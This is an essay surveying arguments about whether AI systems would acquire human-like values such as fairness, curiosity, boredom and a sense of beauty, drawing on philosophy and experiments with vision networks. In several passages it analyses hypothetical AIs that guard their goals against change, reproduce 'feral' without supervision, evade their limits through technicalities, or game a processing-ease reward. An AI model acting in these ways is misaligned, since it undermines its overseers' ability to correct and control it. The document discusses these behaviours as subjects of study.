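People need friends and trading partners partly because they cannot copy themselves. Beren gives the example of an Egyptian pharaoh who wants a larger empire. He has to send a general, who may decide to become pharaoh instead, and appoint officials, who may keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it.

Some of Beren's critics think this undermines his argument. An AI that obtains more computer chips can run more copies of itself, which can then obtain more chips. Copies that want exactly the same thing do not need affection to stay together or anger to punish cheats. An AI that grew this way might outcompete a society of different AIs that had to spend effort building trust. Copies could come to differ, especially over long distances, and Beren expects some parts of a very large mind to start reproducing for their own benefit,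 which he calls "mind cancer". A large mind would then need defences against its own parts, but these would be more like a body's response to a tumour than like fairness.

Separate AIs could also merge. Beren hopes that a merged "super-mind" would have to offer values broad enough to attract new members, since a mind that doesn't care about paperclips would not join one that does. A critic objected that such a mind would join if the super-mind gave its goals some weight. A super-mind that wants paperclips could absorb a mind that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power, and the result would care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. Both would gain without having to value anything that people value, and the goals of anyone with no bargaining power would get no weight.

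Miller and colleagues show how badly a series of such deals can go. A paperclip-loving AI and a thumbtack-loving AI merge their goals, giving each equal weight. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their new standard the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The AI that loved paperclips now wants to rid the universe of them, even though each change it accepted seemed worthwhile at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI should refuse any later change that would make things worse by its original goals. They add that partners will trust an AI less if its new goals would be easy to change again.

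### Fair to whom, and for how long?

Critics also pointed out that even if none of this happened, evolution could have made people cooperate through quite different instincts. AIs might likewise have something that serves the same purpose as friendship but resembles it no more than a crab's leg resembles a mouse's.

AIs could also treat one another fairly and leave people out, since the pressure to be fair comes from partners who have something to offer or can do harm. The optimistic essay *malthusian competition not as bad as it seems* argues that people will always have something to offer if others respect their property. By the principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is worse at everything can gain by doing what they are least bad at. A reader replied with an example in which a person can turn one unit of raw material into one paperclip or two staples, and an AI can turn it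 into three of either. The person has the comparative advantage in staples, because they give up half a paperclip for each staple they make, while the AI gives up a whole one. But nobody with a unit of material will give it to the person for two staples when an AI would make three. In this example, a person who owns nothing but their labour starves, though nobody has cheated anyone.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in 2025 whether good values could compete successfully against rivals that care only about power. He includes beauty, pleasure, leisure and concern for the weak among the things at stake. He is fairly optimistic about arms races and similar contests, because every side would prefer to spend less and so has a reason to agree on limits.

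Carlsmith worries more about good values that are themselves a handicap. They would undermine the usual reassurance that an agent with good values can use the same strategies as a ruthless one, gather just as much, and spend it on better things at the end. His counterexample is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as it can. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that had any use for the galaxy would not do this, so it might fall behind. It could not negotiate with the locust either, because the locust wants the burning itself. Agents that refuse to lie, or that have to protect frail human beings, may also be at a disadvantage.

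Carlsmith leaves open that a world of locusts could have some value. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they would be conscious if consciousness comes with any intelligent mind that can reflect on itself. He is less hopeful about beauty. Some people think beauty is only good function, as in a gazelle, but he finds missiles not very beautiful and factories only a little more so.

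He concludes that the best futures would probably need limits on competition, at least to stop agents like these from becoming powerful, and the control this would take frightens him. The need for such control is also a problem for Beren's argument. AIs are supposed to learn fairness because none of them can dominate the others, but somebody would need a great deal of power to stop the locusts from gaining it.

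For now, people largely decide which AIs get copied. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and AI, notes that buyers may favour docile and obedient systems even in a ruthless market. It warns instead about AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision. Selection by buyers may well prevent the worst outcomes, but it rewards AIs for doing what their owners want, and an obedient AI would treat other people only as fairly as its owner wished.

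## The argument that these values need not arise

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that curiosity, boredom and a sense of fairness serve useful functions for people, but deny that another mind would have to perform those functions in the same way. Yudkowsky made the core of the argument in two essays of January 2009, *Value is Fragile* and *In Praise of Boredom*. He and Soares developed it in 2025 in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They discuss curiosity in the most detail but think the same reasoning applies to friendship, honour and most other parts of human psychology.

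### Digging without delight

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind can investigate without delighting in discovery. Their opponents reason that a mind without this delight would never investigate anything and would eventually miss a fact it needed, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a false dilemma. Human curiosity includes an urge to investigate, pleasure in finding the answer, a belief that knowledge is worth having, and even some fondness for a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container. Only the investigating helps a mind reach its other goals, and a mind can decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information.

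Suppose an agent notices an odd patch of ground. Digging uses up 2 points, and there is a 1% chance of a find worth 500. That chance is worth 0.01 × 500 = 5 points on average, so digging gains 5 − 2 = 3, and the agent digs. It does not have to enjoy digging or wonder what is down there. If digging used up 6 points, the average result would be −1 and the agent would walk on.

The agent can also work out what a clue is worth. Suppose a detector could show for certain whether there is treasure. If digging costs 2, the agent would dig even without the detector, so having it would save that cost 99 times in 100, and the agent should pay up to 1.98 for it. If digging costs 6, the agent would not dig without the detector, which is therefore worth 0.01 × (500 − 6) = 4.94.

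It is unclear where the 1% comes from, since treasure hunters rarely know their odds. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people who dig "for no reason" also rely on an estimate, which they got from evolution. People are very curious about a strange squawk in the bathroom, but not about whether their hand is still attached to their wrist in the morning. A mind without such feelings could study past cases in which idle investigation proved useful and set aside some effort for more of it. It might investigate every squawk, dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort, and change this policy as results came in.

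Yudkowsky and Soares think a mind that calculated what was worth learning would choose better than people do. People were long satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor threw lightning bolts. The physics of lightning is far more useful, but students today often find it dull because evolution has not had time to make physics exciting. Yudkowsky and Soares also think calculation would keep a mind from wasting time on puzzle games.

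They think a superintelligence would most likely decide what to investigate by calculation, though it might use some other method. They are more confident that it will not care about human-like curiosity, which is only one way to make that decision and, in their view, an inefficient one.

### The best cheesecake, forever

Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom in the same way. Boredom makes people explore, and without it they might keep doing the same thing and miss something better. But an agent can also explore because it has worked out that exploring is useful. If it faces a row of levers that give different rewards, and it doesn't have time to pull them all, it should try some and then pull the best one until time runs out.

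One example is a hypothetical superintelligence that wants to eat as many cheesecakes as possible, with tastier ones counting for more. It cannot calculate the tastiest recipe in advance, so it has to try them. If it controlled a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind of cheesecake once. When it expected almost no further improvement, it would turn all the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake it had found and eat those until the end of time.

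This is the right plan for an agent with that goal. Using another galaxy for experiments reduces the total by at most a billionth, because the experimental cakes still count for something. The experiments are worth running if the agent expects them to improve the recipe by more than about one part in a billion. An agent with so much to gain will explore far more thoroughly than any human baker. But if recipes eventually stop improving, trying a new one becomes a small loss by the agent's own standard. The agent may know that a person would find its life unbearably dull, but that gives it no reason to change, because avoiding dullness is not one of its goals.

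Most people would think such a future had gone badly wrong. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* is an attempt to say what is missing. People do not tire of breathing or of living under the same laws of physics, but they do tire of replaying one level of Super Mario Brothers, and changing the colour of a few pixels would not help. He suggests that people want novelty at a middle level, in activities that still have something to teach them. Evolution may have given people this desire because it made them explore, but they now want novelty for its own sake, which makes it a final value.

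Other minds might be more or less easily bored than ours. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game forever, perhaps while unconscious machines look for a better one. Aliens who were more easily bored than we are might look at one day in one human life and have no interest in the rest of us. He thinks that two species would enjoy visiting each other only if their versions of boredom were similar.

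### The cube maximiser and the car-door pill

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI without curiosity or boredom need not choose to acquire them, even though people get so much pleasure from new things. They consider an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Suppose it correctly predicts that, with human feelings, it would be happy and would never want to change back. It would still decline, because it would also predict that its happier self would make fewer cubes, spending some of the resources on happiness instead.

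Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine the reverse, in which an alien offers you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg not to be cured, but that is no reason to take it now. This is the drive to protect one's goals that Omohundro described. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, another page of the supplement, they add that the AI is not making a mistake about what is fun, because it was never trying to have fun.

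Even an AI that cared about feeling good would have little reason to become curious. Opening a car door is useful because it lets people get in and go shopping. Nobody wishes for a pill that makes opening car doors delightful, and someone who took one might keep opening and closing the door and never reach the shop. Similarly, an AI that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would gain nothing by enjoying it. If it wanted pleasure, it could make itself feel good all the time.

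The car-door example is persuasive about curiosity, because an AI can benefit from exploring without anyone else knowing its motives. It is less persuasive about fairness, because partners may reward the motive itself, as they do with Bostrom's bargainer. Developers could also favour AIs that seem to love learning, for instance because they find such AIs pleasant to work with.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI that starts with a curiosity drive might later replace it with a more efficient calculation. This fits poorly with the argument about the cubes. An AI that wants novelty for its own sake has the same reason to keep that desire as the cube maximiser has to keep wanting cubes, and it would not regard a puzzle game as a waste. They seem to recognise this, since a footnote limits the prediction to AIs that do not already prefer to explore "in an emotional way". An AI would therefore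 discard curiosity only if it regarded curiosity as a tool, or cared about it much less than about something else. The final values that training first produces could then last a very long time.

### Why people wince

Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar account of kindness in *Human Values Are Contingent*, using the example that people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. They guess that our ancestors lived in groups where it helped to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but these primates had similar brains, so each could predict what another would feel or do by imagining itself in the other's position. Evolution never fully separated this imagining from the primate's own feelings, so imagining another's pain hurts a little.

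An AI has no toes or pain nerves, so it could not take this shortcut and would have to learn about people as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares give the analogy of someone who has seen only human arms and expects a robot arm to need soft skin and blood. Human arms have both because of what evolution could easily build, but a metal arm works well on electricity.

They suspect that kindness might be uncommon even among evolved aliens. A species that was good at arithmetic before it began living in large groups might have evolved exact instincts about kin, caring twice as much about a relative who shared half its genes as about one who shared a quarter, and might have based its alliances with everyone else on explicit agreements. They think accidents of culture matter too. In their reading of history, the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God did much to end slavery,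 and they do not know whether people would have reached the same conclusion without it. They would be sad but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think an AI is much less likely to do so.

This is a plausible story about primates, though they admit that the truth is probably more complicated. It is harder to apply to language models. A primate starts with its own mind and uses it to understand others. A language model first learns to write like millions of people, and only then do developers train it to speak as one character. This doesn't mean the model feels anything when it writes about a broken toe, but it has a detailed model of human feeling from the beginning, which an AI that learned only from chess or physics would lack. The argument from primate history is therefore stronger against convergence than against inheritance.

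### Minds that are not tidy

The cube maximiser has a single, precise goal, but developers do not build AIs by writing down a goal. They reward a large network for its behaviour, and the network acquires whatever motives produce that behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several rival predictions about these motives in a post on what it calls the behavioral selection model. Some researchers expect a collection of habits of thought, each active in certain situations. Others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each prediction is defensible because an AI with any of these motives could behave in the ways that training rewards.

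Training that rewards discoveries will reward both an AI that loves discovery and one that calculates the value of information, provided they make the discoveries. It is therefore hard to see why training would most likely produce the AI that calculates, even if calculation would be the most efficient method for an ideal mind.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They do not expect real AIs to care only about cheesecake, and they imagine one that wants 200 strange things. They accept that language models might come to want some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did, and that an AI rewarded early for exploring at random might acquire its own instincts about what is worth finding out. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they allow for an "interestingness" drive, though they doubt that people would be the most interesting thing it could find. They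 insist only that an AI's messy mix of drives would differ from the human one.

People who make this argument also expect an AI's messy preferences to become more consistent. An AI with limited resources gets more of whatever it wants by using them efficiently, and they think training for efficiency tends to produce preferences that one could add up into a single score. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by the AI researcher Katja Grace, includes a version of this idea in its outline of the usual case for AI risk, and lists what she considers holes in that case. Even if the idea is right, training for efficiency would only make an AI's preferences consistent with one another. An AI could consistently want novelty and give up resources for it, just as people spend money to travel.

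A messy AI might also take up new values more easily than the cube maximiser. People sometimes acquire a taste on purpose, for instance by listening to opera until they like it, and they do not usually think of this as betraying their old goals. They do it partly because they already want to enjoy more things. An AI without that wish would lack this reason to acquire new tastes, so the argument still depends on what the AI wanted to begin with.

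### Minds that cannot calculate everything

Schmidhuber wanted to build curiosity into machines because real learners have limited computing power, but calculating the value of information also uses some of that power. Digging for the treasure is worth 3, so an agent that would spend 4 deciding whether to dig should instead follow a simple rule such as "dig when it is cheap". In Scientific American in 2020, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou noted that AI researchers had suggested machines might need a boredom module to learn on their own. He worried about what such a machine would do when nothing around it was interesting enough.

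This is a good reason to expect something like curiosity or boredom in a weak learner. More capable AIs can calculate more, but they also face harder questions. A superintelligence choosing between two areas of mathematics could not know the value of theorems nobody had thought of yet, so it would still need rules about where to look.

An agent can follow a rule without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to spend some time on apparently unimportant topics because experience has shown that this is useful in the long run, and to stop if experience began to show the opposite. A limited mind needs habits of exploration, but it could explore for millions of years without wanting novelty for its own sake.

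### Does every goal-seeker get bored?

Some critics say that boredom is an instrumental drive, like the desire for energy and computing power. Machines often fail because they get stuck repeating something, so nearly any AI with a goal will learn to stop doing what no longer works. One critic gives the example of a gold-mining AI that would never get bored of digging holes but would get bored of scientific research that made no profit.

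Yudkowsky expects much the same behaviour. His paperclip maximiser first puts a lot of effort into finding better ways to make paperclips, then less as the improvements get smaller, and finally makes paperclips by the best method it knows. The two sides disagree mostly about whether to call this shift boredom. The critic does, but Yudkowsky uses the word for a desire for new things that remains when they are no longer useful. The gold miner lacks that desire, since it is happy to dig holes forever.

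A better objection is that new things may never stop being useful. An AI whose rivals keep inventing things cannot settle on one recipe, because a competitor will find a better one. Another critic made this point by comparing animals. Parrots and dogs suffer when they have nothing to do, while spiders and sea urchins seem not to mind. The animals that get bored tend to live long lives in varied surroundings, where they have to learn. The critic concludes that if AIs go on competing, only minds that keep learning will remain powerful, and boredom will come with the learning. But the critic grants that Earth has no independently evolved minds to compare, and parrots and dogs share an ancestor whose brain already learned from reward.

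*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 LessWrong essay, extends the objection to an AI with no rivals left. Such an AI would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee. The author also thinks that a goal like making paperclips takes effort to keep, because the AI has to work out what counts as a paperclip each time its picture of physics changes. The human urge to see the next valley grew into a wish to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the author expects the goals of AIs to broaden in a similar way, with the AIs that last coming to value intelligence itself.

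The author admits that an AI can act curious without valuing curiosity for its own sake, but argues that selection would favour AIs that do value it, or something close to it. A reader pointed to ants, which are very successful without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few brilliant ones. Even if the author is right, an AI that valued intelligence above everything would have no particular reason to love music or treat anyone fairly. The author grants that such an AI might not care whether people survive.

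### What one missing value costs

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that if an AI had almost every human value except boredom, the future it made would still be nearly worthless, because it would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. He gives two similar cases. One AI wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend but does not care whether it really did. Another makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though he is unsure whether such an AI is possible.

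Carlsmith questions this in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), saying that a fair number of people, including some of his friends, would approve of a future that repeated the best experience forever, or one spent in a machine that simulated a good life. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay on boredom made the related point that plenty of people are happy to play Mario Kart thousands of times. Someone who thinks that every happy moment counts equally, whatever came before it, would call the repeated future wonderful. Yudkowsky's first example therefore rests on a contested view about what makes a life good. Few people would defend a universe of titanium cubes, so this objection helps only if an AI already shares most human values.

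Yudkowsky also argues more generally that small differences matter because two sets of values can agree about ordinary choices but disagree completely when an agent can choose among everything that is physically possible. Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Both would cure a painful disease. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might leave it empty.

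Carlsmith points out that this argument seems to apply to people as well as to AIs. Any two people differ at least slightly in what they value, so each might be horrified by the universe the other would build. He calls it a convenient and so far undefended assumption that people would come to agree if they thought long enough. He concludes that much of the danger comes from letting any single agent decide everything, though he does not think having many AIs would be enough by itself.

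Yudkowsky now relies less on the idea of a near miss, in which an AI gets everything right except, say, music and freedom. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that the 2025 book does not lean heavily on the old thesis, because current methods are too crude to come that close. He expects AIs to have goals that roughly match human goals in training but differ greatly outside it.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. But he thinks values that limit an agent's actions are less fragile. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. Such an AI might still refuse to lie whenever it matters. He compares this AI to software that recognises cats, which can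 correctly label nearly every photograph even if its idea of the most catlike picture possible would look bizarre to a person.

Fairness mostly works as a limit on what an AI may do. An AI that refused to cheat people could have a slightly odd idea of cheating and still treat them well. Beauty is more often something to create, and an AI that tried to make the universe as beautiful as possible would carry any oddity in its taste to an extreme. But Carlsmith warns that limits can also fail, because an AI that badly wants something its limits forbid will look for a way to get it that technically breaks none of them. A more capable AI is more likely to find one.

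## Whether beauty is a by-product of efficient perception

Biologists call a trait a by-product if it exists only because it came along with something useful. Blood is red because the molecule that carries oxygen is red, and the colour itself did not help our ancestors. If the sense of beauty is a by-product of seeing and hearing well, any machine that perceived the world efficiently might have that sense too, even if it did not need it or choose to acquire it.

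For AI to come to value beauty as a by-product of efficient perception, it would have to find much the same things easy to perceive as people do, and it would have to like what it found easy. Experiments with artificial vision networks, which are programs that learn to interpret images, provide some evidence that good perceivers organise the visual world in similar ways, but very little that a machine would like any of what it perceives.

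### Easy on the mind

Processing fluency is the ease with which a mind perceives and understands something. In 2004 the psychologists Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman proposed that people enjoy looking at things partly because those things are easy to process. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) restates and revises the theory. In the original version, ease feels good because it is a sign that the mind is working efficiently, and because easy things are often familiar and therefore probably safe.

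People like symmetrical designs, pictures they have seen before and typical examples of a category, all of which are easy to recognise. They prefer names that are easy to pronounce, and investors buy more of a stock if its ticker symbol is pronounceable. Pictures that are easy to recognise also produce more activity in the muscle used for smiling.

Any one of these preferences might have another cause, but an experiment with androgynous faces is harder to explain in another way. When participants only had to say whether a picture showed a face, they found these faces easy and liked them. When they had to sort faces into male and female, they found the same faces difficult and disliked them. Since the pictures were the same, the difference must have come from the task. This suggests that a machine with different tasks would find different things pleasant, if it found anything pleasant.

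The best-known problem with the theory is that the easiest things to see, such as a blank white wall, are dull. If ease alone determined what people like, they would like pictures less and less as the pictures became more complex. The paper *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* describes mixed evidence. Some experiments find that decline, some find that people like complex pictures more, and others find that they like moderately complex ones best.

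Yoo and colleagues answer that expectations and goals change the effect of ease. A Jackson Pollock painting looks chaotic, so a viewer may be pleased to find it surprisingly easy to take in. People also sometimes want to be puzzled. When experimenters put participants in an exploratory frame of mind, those participants preferred unusual patterns to typical ones, while a control group did not. Subject matter also affects people's judgments, since they admire Picasso's *Guernica* partly for its message about war.

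These additions are sensible, but they make the theory harder to test, because it can now explain a liking for either ease or difficulty. Yoo and colleagues do predict that people will like ambiguous art when they only want to think about it and dislike it when they need a definite conclusion, but nobody has tested this. The additions also weaken the case that machines would share human taste. If people's enjoyment depends on both their goals and their perception, a machine that perceives as well as they do but has different goals may enjoy something else.

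### Ease now and ease later

A mathematical model of beauty deals with boredom by rewarding learning as well as ease. The psychologist Aenne Brielmann and the neuroscientist Peter Dayan assume that people want to perceive and predict the world well, and that aesthetic value indicates how well they are doing. The observer in their model carries a set of expectations about what it is likely to see, and it adjusts them a little after everything it sees. In outline, as Brielmann and Dayan (2021) present it in *A computational model of aesthetic value*, the value of a stimulus is a weighted sum of two quantities:

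aesthetic value = *a* × *r* + *b* × Δ*V*

Here *r* is the ease of processing the stimulus now, defined as the logarithm of the stimulus's probability under the observer's current expectations. *V* is the average ease of processing the observer can expect from future stimuli, and Δ*V* is how much the current stimulus improves it. *V* equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the observer will meet in the long run and what it currently expects. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match.

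Suppose pictures differ only in complexity, measured by a single number. The observer's expectations form a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, but the pictures it will see in the long run are centred on 2. Each picture the observer sees moves the centre of its expectations a tenth of the way toward that picture's complexity. Let *a* be 1 and *b* be 5, ignoring the constants.

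A picture with complexity 0 is as easy as possible, so *r* is 0, but the observer learns nothing from it, and its value is 0. A picture with complexity 1 is a little harder, so *r* is −0.5. It moves the centre to 0.1, which raises *V* from −2 to about −1.8, and five times that gain is almost 1, so the picture's value is about 0.48. The observer learns more from a picture with complexity 2, but that picture is so much harder that its value is about −0.1. The observer therefore likes the moderately complex picture best. If it looks at that picture repeatedly, its expectations settle at that complexity, it has nothing left to learn, and the value falls to 0, so it becomes bored.

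Brielmann and Dayan's reward for learning resembles Schmidhuber's compression progress, but it counts only learning that will make future experience easier. Learning a discarded encryption key would bring no reward, since the observer will never need it again. Their observer can also keep enjoying what it already understands, whereas Schmidhuber's gets no reward once it stops improving.

Brielmann and Dayan assume that the things an observer will meet stay the same, but a powerful AI could change them. If it were rewarded for ease of processing, a simple way to earn that reward would be to make the future monotonous.

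Brielmann and Dayan fitted a simple version of the model to an earlier experiment in which people had rated the beauty of patterns that varied in symmetry and complexity. The model also reproduced the effects of seeing something repeatedly. In a later test, 59 people rated 55 pictures of dogs that software had made by blending photographs. The model took its description of each picture from a network that recognises objects. Its estimates had a median correlation of 0.65 with a person's own ratings, while the group's average ratings barely predicted what an individual would like. The model also explained the ratings better when it received the pictures in the order the person had seen them, as it should if people were learning as they went along.

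This is good evidence that ease and learning affect liking, at least for simple patterns and dogs. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* points out that the model does not cover pleasures that are not mainly sensory, such as those of plot and character. It also shows that a machine would share human taste only if it were rewarded for perceiving well. Many AI systems calculate how probable an image or a sentence is, but that alone would not make them enjoy the probable ones.

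### What it costs to look

Easy perception may be pleasant because it saves energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and the visual system accounts for nearly half of that. In *Less is more*, Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025) suggest that people evolved to enjoy sights that take little energy to process. They used ratings of 4,914 photographs by 1,118 people in Canada and the United States, who had been asked "How much do you enjoy looking at this image?" and answered on a five-point scale. About 50 people rated each photograph.

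Tang and colleagues first ran the photographs through VGG19, a network trained to classify pictures of objects and scenes. They counted how many neurons each picture activated and used the count as a stand-in for energy. People tended to prefer pictures that activated fewer neurons, but the correlation was only −0.16, so the count accounted for less than 3% of the variation in liking. When Tang and colleagues gave each layer of the network its own weight, the counts together accounted for 13.3%. *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty* (Dibot, Tieo and colleagues, 2023) had already used a related measure, which reflects how much of a network's activity is concentrated in a few neurons.

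Tang and colleagues then used brain scans of four people who had looked at the same photographs, one of whom saw only some of them. Activity was slightly lower for well-liked pictures in most of the visual areas they examined. The strongest correlation, in a region that responds to scenes, was −0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. A region that responds to objects showed no relationship. Activity was higher for well-liked pictures in a network of regions that other researchers have linked to thinking about oneself.

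The effect seems to be real but small, and Tang and colleagues are cautious about its cause. Pictures that take little energy to process may also be simpler, and nobody has yet varied the energy while keeping complexity fixed. The volunteers in the scanner saw many pictures in a row, each only briefly, which may have encouraged snap reactions. *How energy efficiency in the brain shapes our aesthetic preferences* (Pereira, 2025), the University of Toronto's account of the study, mentions that people admire the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel when they have time to study it, even though it is very complex.

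In the same account, Walther suggests that part of beauty may be "our visual system rewarding itself for doing its job efficiently". This reward saves the brain energy by leading people to look for sights that are easier to process. An AI would have less reason to work this way. The chips that run most vision networks multiply by zero much as they multiply by any other number, so an inactive neuron saves little. Developers could reward a system for choosing inputs it could process efficiently, but it would then like whatever suited its own hardware, which might not be what people find beautiful.

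### Networks that only see

Stronger evidence that machines and people perceive alike comes from *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well 180 vision networks could predict the feelings that pictures give people. Most of the networks had learned only to process images, for instance by naming the object in a photograph, and none had trained on ratings of feelings. The main test used 900 photographs that people had rated for beauty, pleasantness and emotional arousal. A second set of pictures, which included paintings, buildings and faces, had ratings of beauty only.

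A network computes thousands of numbers from a picture before it produces an answer. Conwell and colleagues looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that matched the picture's average human rating. They worked out the weights from all the pictures but one, predicted the rating of the remaining picture, and repeated this for every picture.

No method can predict the average ratings perfectly, because another group of raters would have given slightly different ones. Conwell and colleagues estimated this limit by splitting the raters in half and comparing the two averages. For beauty in the main set, the limit was a correlation of 0.989, and the typical object-recognition network reached 0.746. Squaring both correlations and dividing the second by the first shows that the network captured 57% of the predictable variation.

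The figure for beauty in the second set was 61%. Across all three kinds of rating, the 72 object-recognition networks averaged 53.5%, and the best network trained only on images reached 72.9%. Beauty was easier to predict than pleasantness or arousal, which is surprising if one thinks of beauty as the more intellectual judgment.

Networks trained on unlabelled photographs predicted beauty as well as networks trained to name objects, so human categories were not essential. However, among 24 networks with the same design and different visual training tasks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes predicted beauty best, ahead of those trained to find edges or judge depth.

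Words seem to add fairly little. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, found that one image-only network captured about 75% of the predictable variation in beauty. Computer-generated descriptions of the same pictures captured at most about 60%.

In the larger survey, the best result, 87%, came from a version of CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned pictures. But some of those captions probably described a sunset as beautiful, so CLIP may have learned human taste from the text. Networks trained only on images are not entirely free of this problem, because people choose what to photograph and which photographs to put online, so their pictures already reflect what they like to look at.

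### Beauty in a random network

One way to remove all such influence is to test a network before it has learned anything, when its connections have random strengths. Shu, Xu and colleagues did this with AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, in *The Spontaneous Emergence of “A Sense of Beauty” in Untrained Deep Neural Networks* (2024). According to Petrova (2026), in *Researchers find AI spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty without training*, they showed it more than 10,000 computer-generated faces of graded attractiveness. Some units responded selectively to particular levels of beauty. Scrambling either the details of a face or their arrangement interfered with the response.

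Shu and colleagues then trained a simple sorting program to use these units to pick the more attractive of two faces. The program did better than one that used units responding only to raw pixels, and it was more accurate when the two faces differed more. They got similar results with VGG-16, another network design, and with photographs of 200 real people from different racial backgrounds.

The other studies found much less in untrained networks. Conwell and colleagues compared each of their 72 object-recognition networks with an untrained copy, and the trained one always performed better, usually by a wide margin. Tang and colleagues ran 1,000 random versions of VGG19, and 396 showed a significant tendency for people to prefer the pictures that activated fewer neurons. Only 18 showed a stronger relationship than the trained network. Training clearly helped, but their claim that the relationship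 appeared only in the trained network is too strong.

These results probably differ because the pictures were different. The artificial faces had similar lighting, backgrounds and hairstyles, so symmetry and proportion were among the few things that varied, and even random filters can respond to those. Predicting which of 900 assorted photographs people find beautiful is easier for a network that has learned to recognise what they show, such as a lake or a rubbish tip.

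Shu and colleagues also chose the units because they responded to beauty. A network has so many units that some will respond to almost anything that varies in a regular way. Untrained networks also have units that respond to the number of dots in a picture, but responding to a property is no reason to think that a network enjoys it. An untrained network also isn't a blank slate, because its designers built it to combine small local details into larger shapes, as animal vision does.

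If most of the ability comes from training, what a machine can easily represent will depend on what it has seen. A household robot would see much the same world as its owners. An AI that learned from radar signals or protein structures might perceive these very well and organise them in ways no person would recognise.

### Nobody has average taste

The networks predict a group's ratings much better than an individual's. Even though Conwell and colleagues fitted new weights for each person, the correlation between their predictions and that person's beauty ratings averaged 0.43. It ranged from 0.67 for the most predictable person to slightly below zero for the least.

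In the main set, the typical network's beauty predictions were closer to the group average than 74% of individual people's ratings were. In the second set, they were closer than everyone's ratings. These results don't show that machines understand human taste better than humans do, because averaging removes the personal part of taste. *Brain's geometries for movements and beauty judgments* cites an estimate that shared taste accounts for 19% of the variation in beauty ratings and personal taste for 58%.

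People agree most about landscapes and least about art, and the networks' predictions follow the same pattern. In the second set, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.88 with ratings of faces but only 0.45 with ratings of art. A machine that had learned the shared part of human taste would therefore agree with most people about a mountain lake but be much less help in choosing a painting for any one of them.

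### Knowing what is beautiful and wanting it

In Conwell and colleagues' survey, the weights that turned each network's numbers into a beauty score were fitted to human ratings. Reversing those ratings and refitting the weights would produce an equally accurate detector of ugliness without changing the network. The network contains information that is useful for telling beautiful pictures from ugly ones, but no preference for either.

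The weights also carried over poorly from one kind of picture to another. Weights fitted to landscapes in one set predicted the beauty of landscapes in the other moderately well, with correlations of about 0.45. Weights fitted to faces barely predicted beauty in the main set, with an average correlation of 0.055. If the networks had a general sense of beauty that researchers only had to find, one would expect the weights for faces to work better.

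Tang and colleagues' count of active neurons avoids this weakness because it needed no fitting to human ratings. But VGG19 does not use the count. It labels pictures by the same procedure however many neurons they activate, and it does not select which picture it processes next.

Conwell and colleagues chose vision networks because these "only see and cannot feel", which let them study how much of human feeling could rest on perception. Something in a person still has to turn perception into liking. *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* gives evidence from brain scans that the visual areas represent a painting's features and that a region at the front of the brain may combine them into an overall value. If so, the vision networks resemble the earlier stages of this process but have nothing that does the job of the last one.

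A system that rated pictures might still not seek out the ones it rated highly. The *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) describes a theory on which liking and wanting depend on separate systems in the brain. It compares liking to the "critic" in some reinforcement-learning programs, which estimates how good a situation is, and wanting to the "actor", which chooses what to do. A critic that scored sunsets highly would not make a program look at them unless the scores affected the program's choices.

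Developers can train a program on crowd ratings to score the beauty of images, then reward an image generator for high scores. Hu's *Machine Neuroaesthetics Is Advancing Computational Creativity* criticizes such scoring programs for reducing many kinds of aesthetic response to one scale. Hu thinks the generators have absorbed richer information about beauty from human culture, which researchers could find and use to judge and steer the generators' output. Hu does not claim that the generators experience beauty. A generator that learned to pursue beauty in this way would have got the goal from people, even if its ability to recognize beauty had developed on its own.

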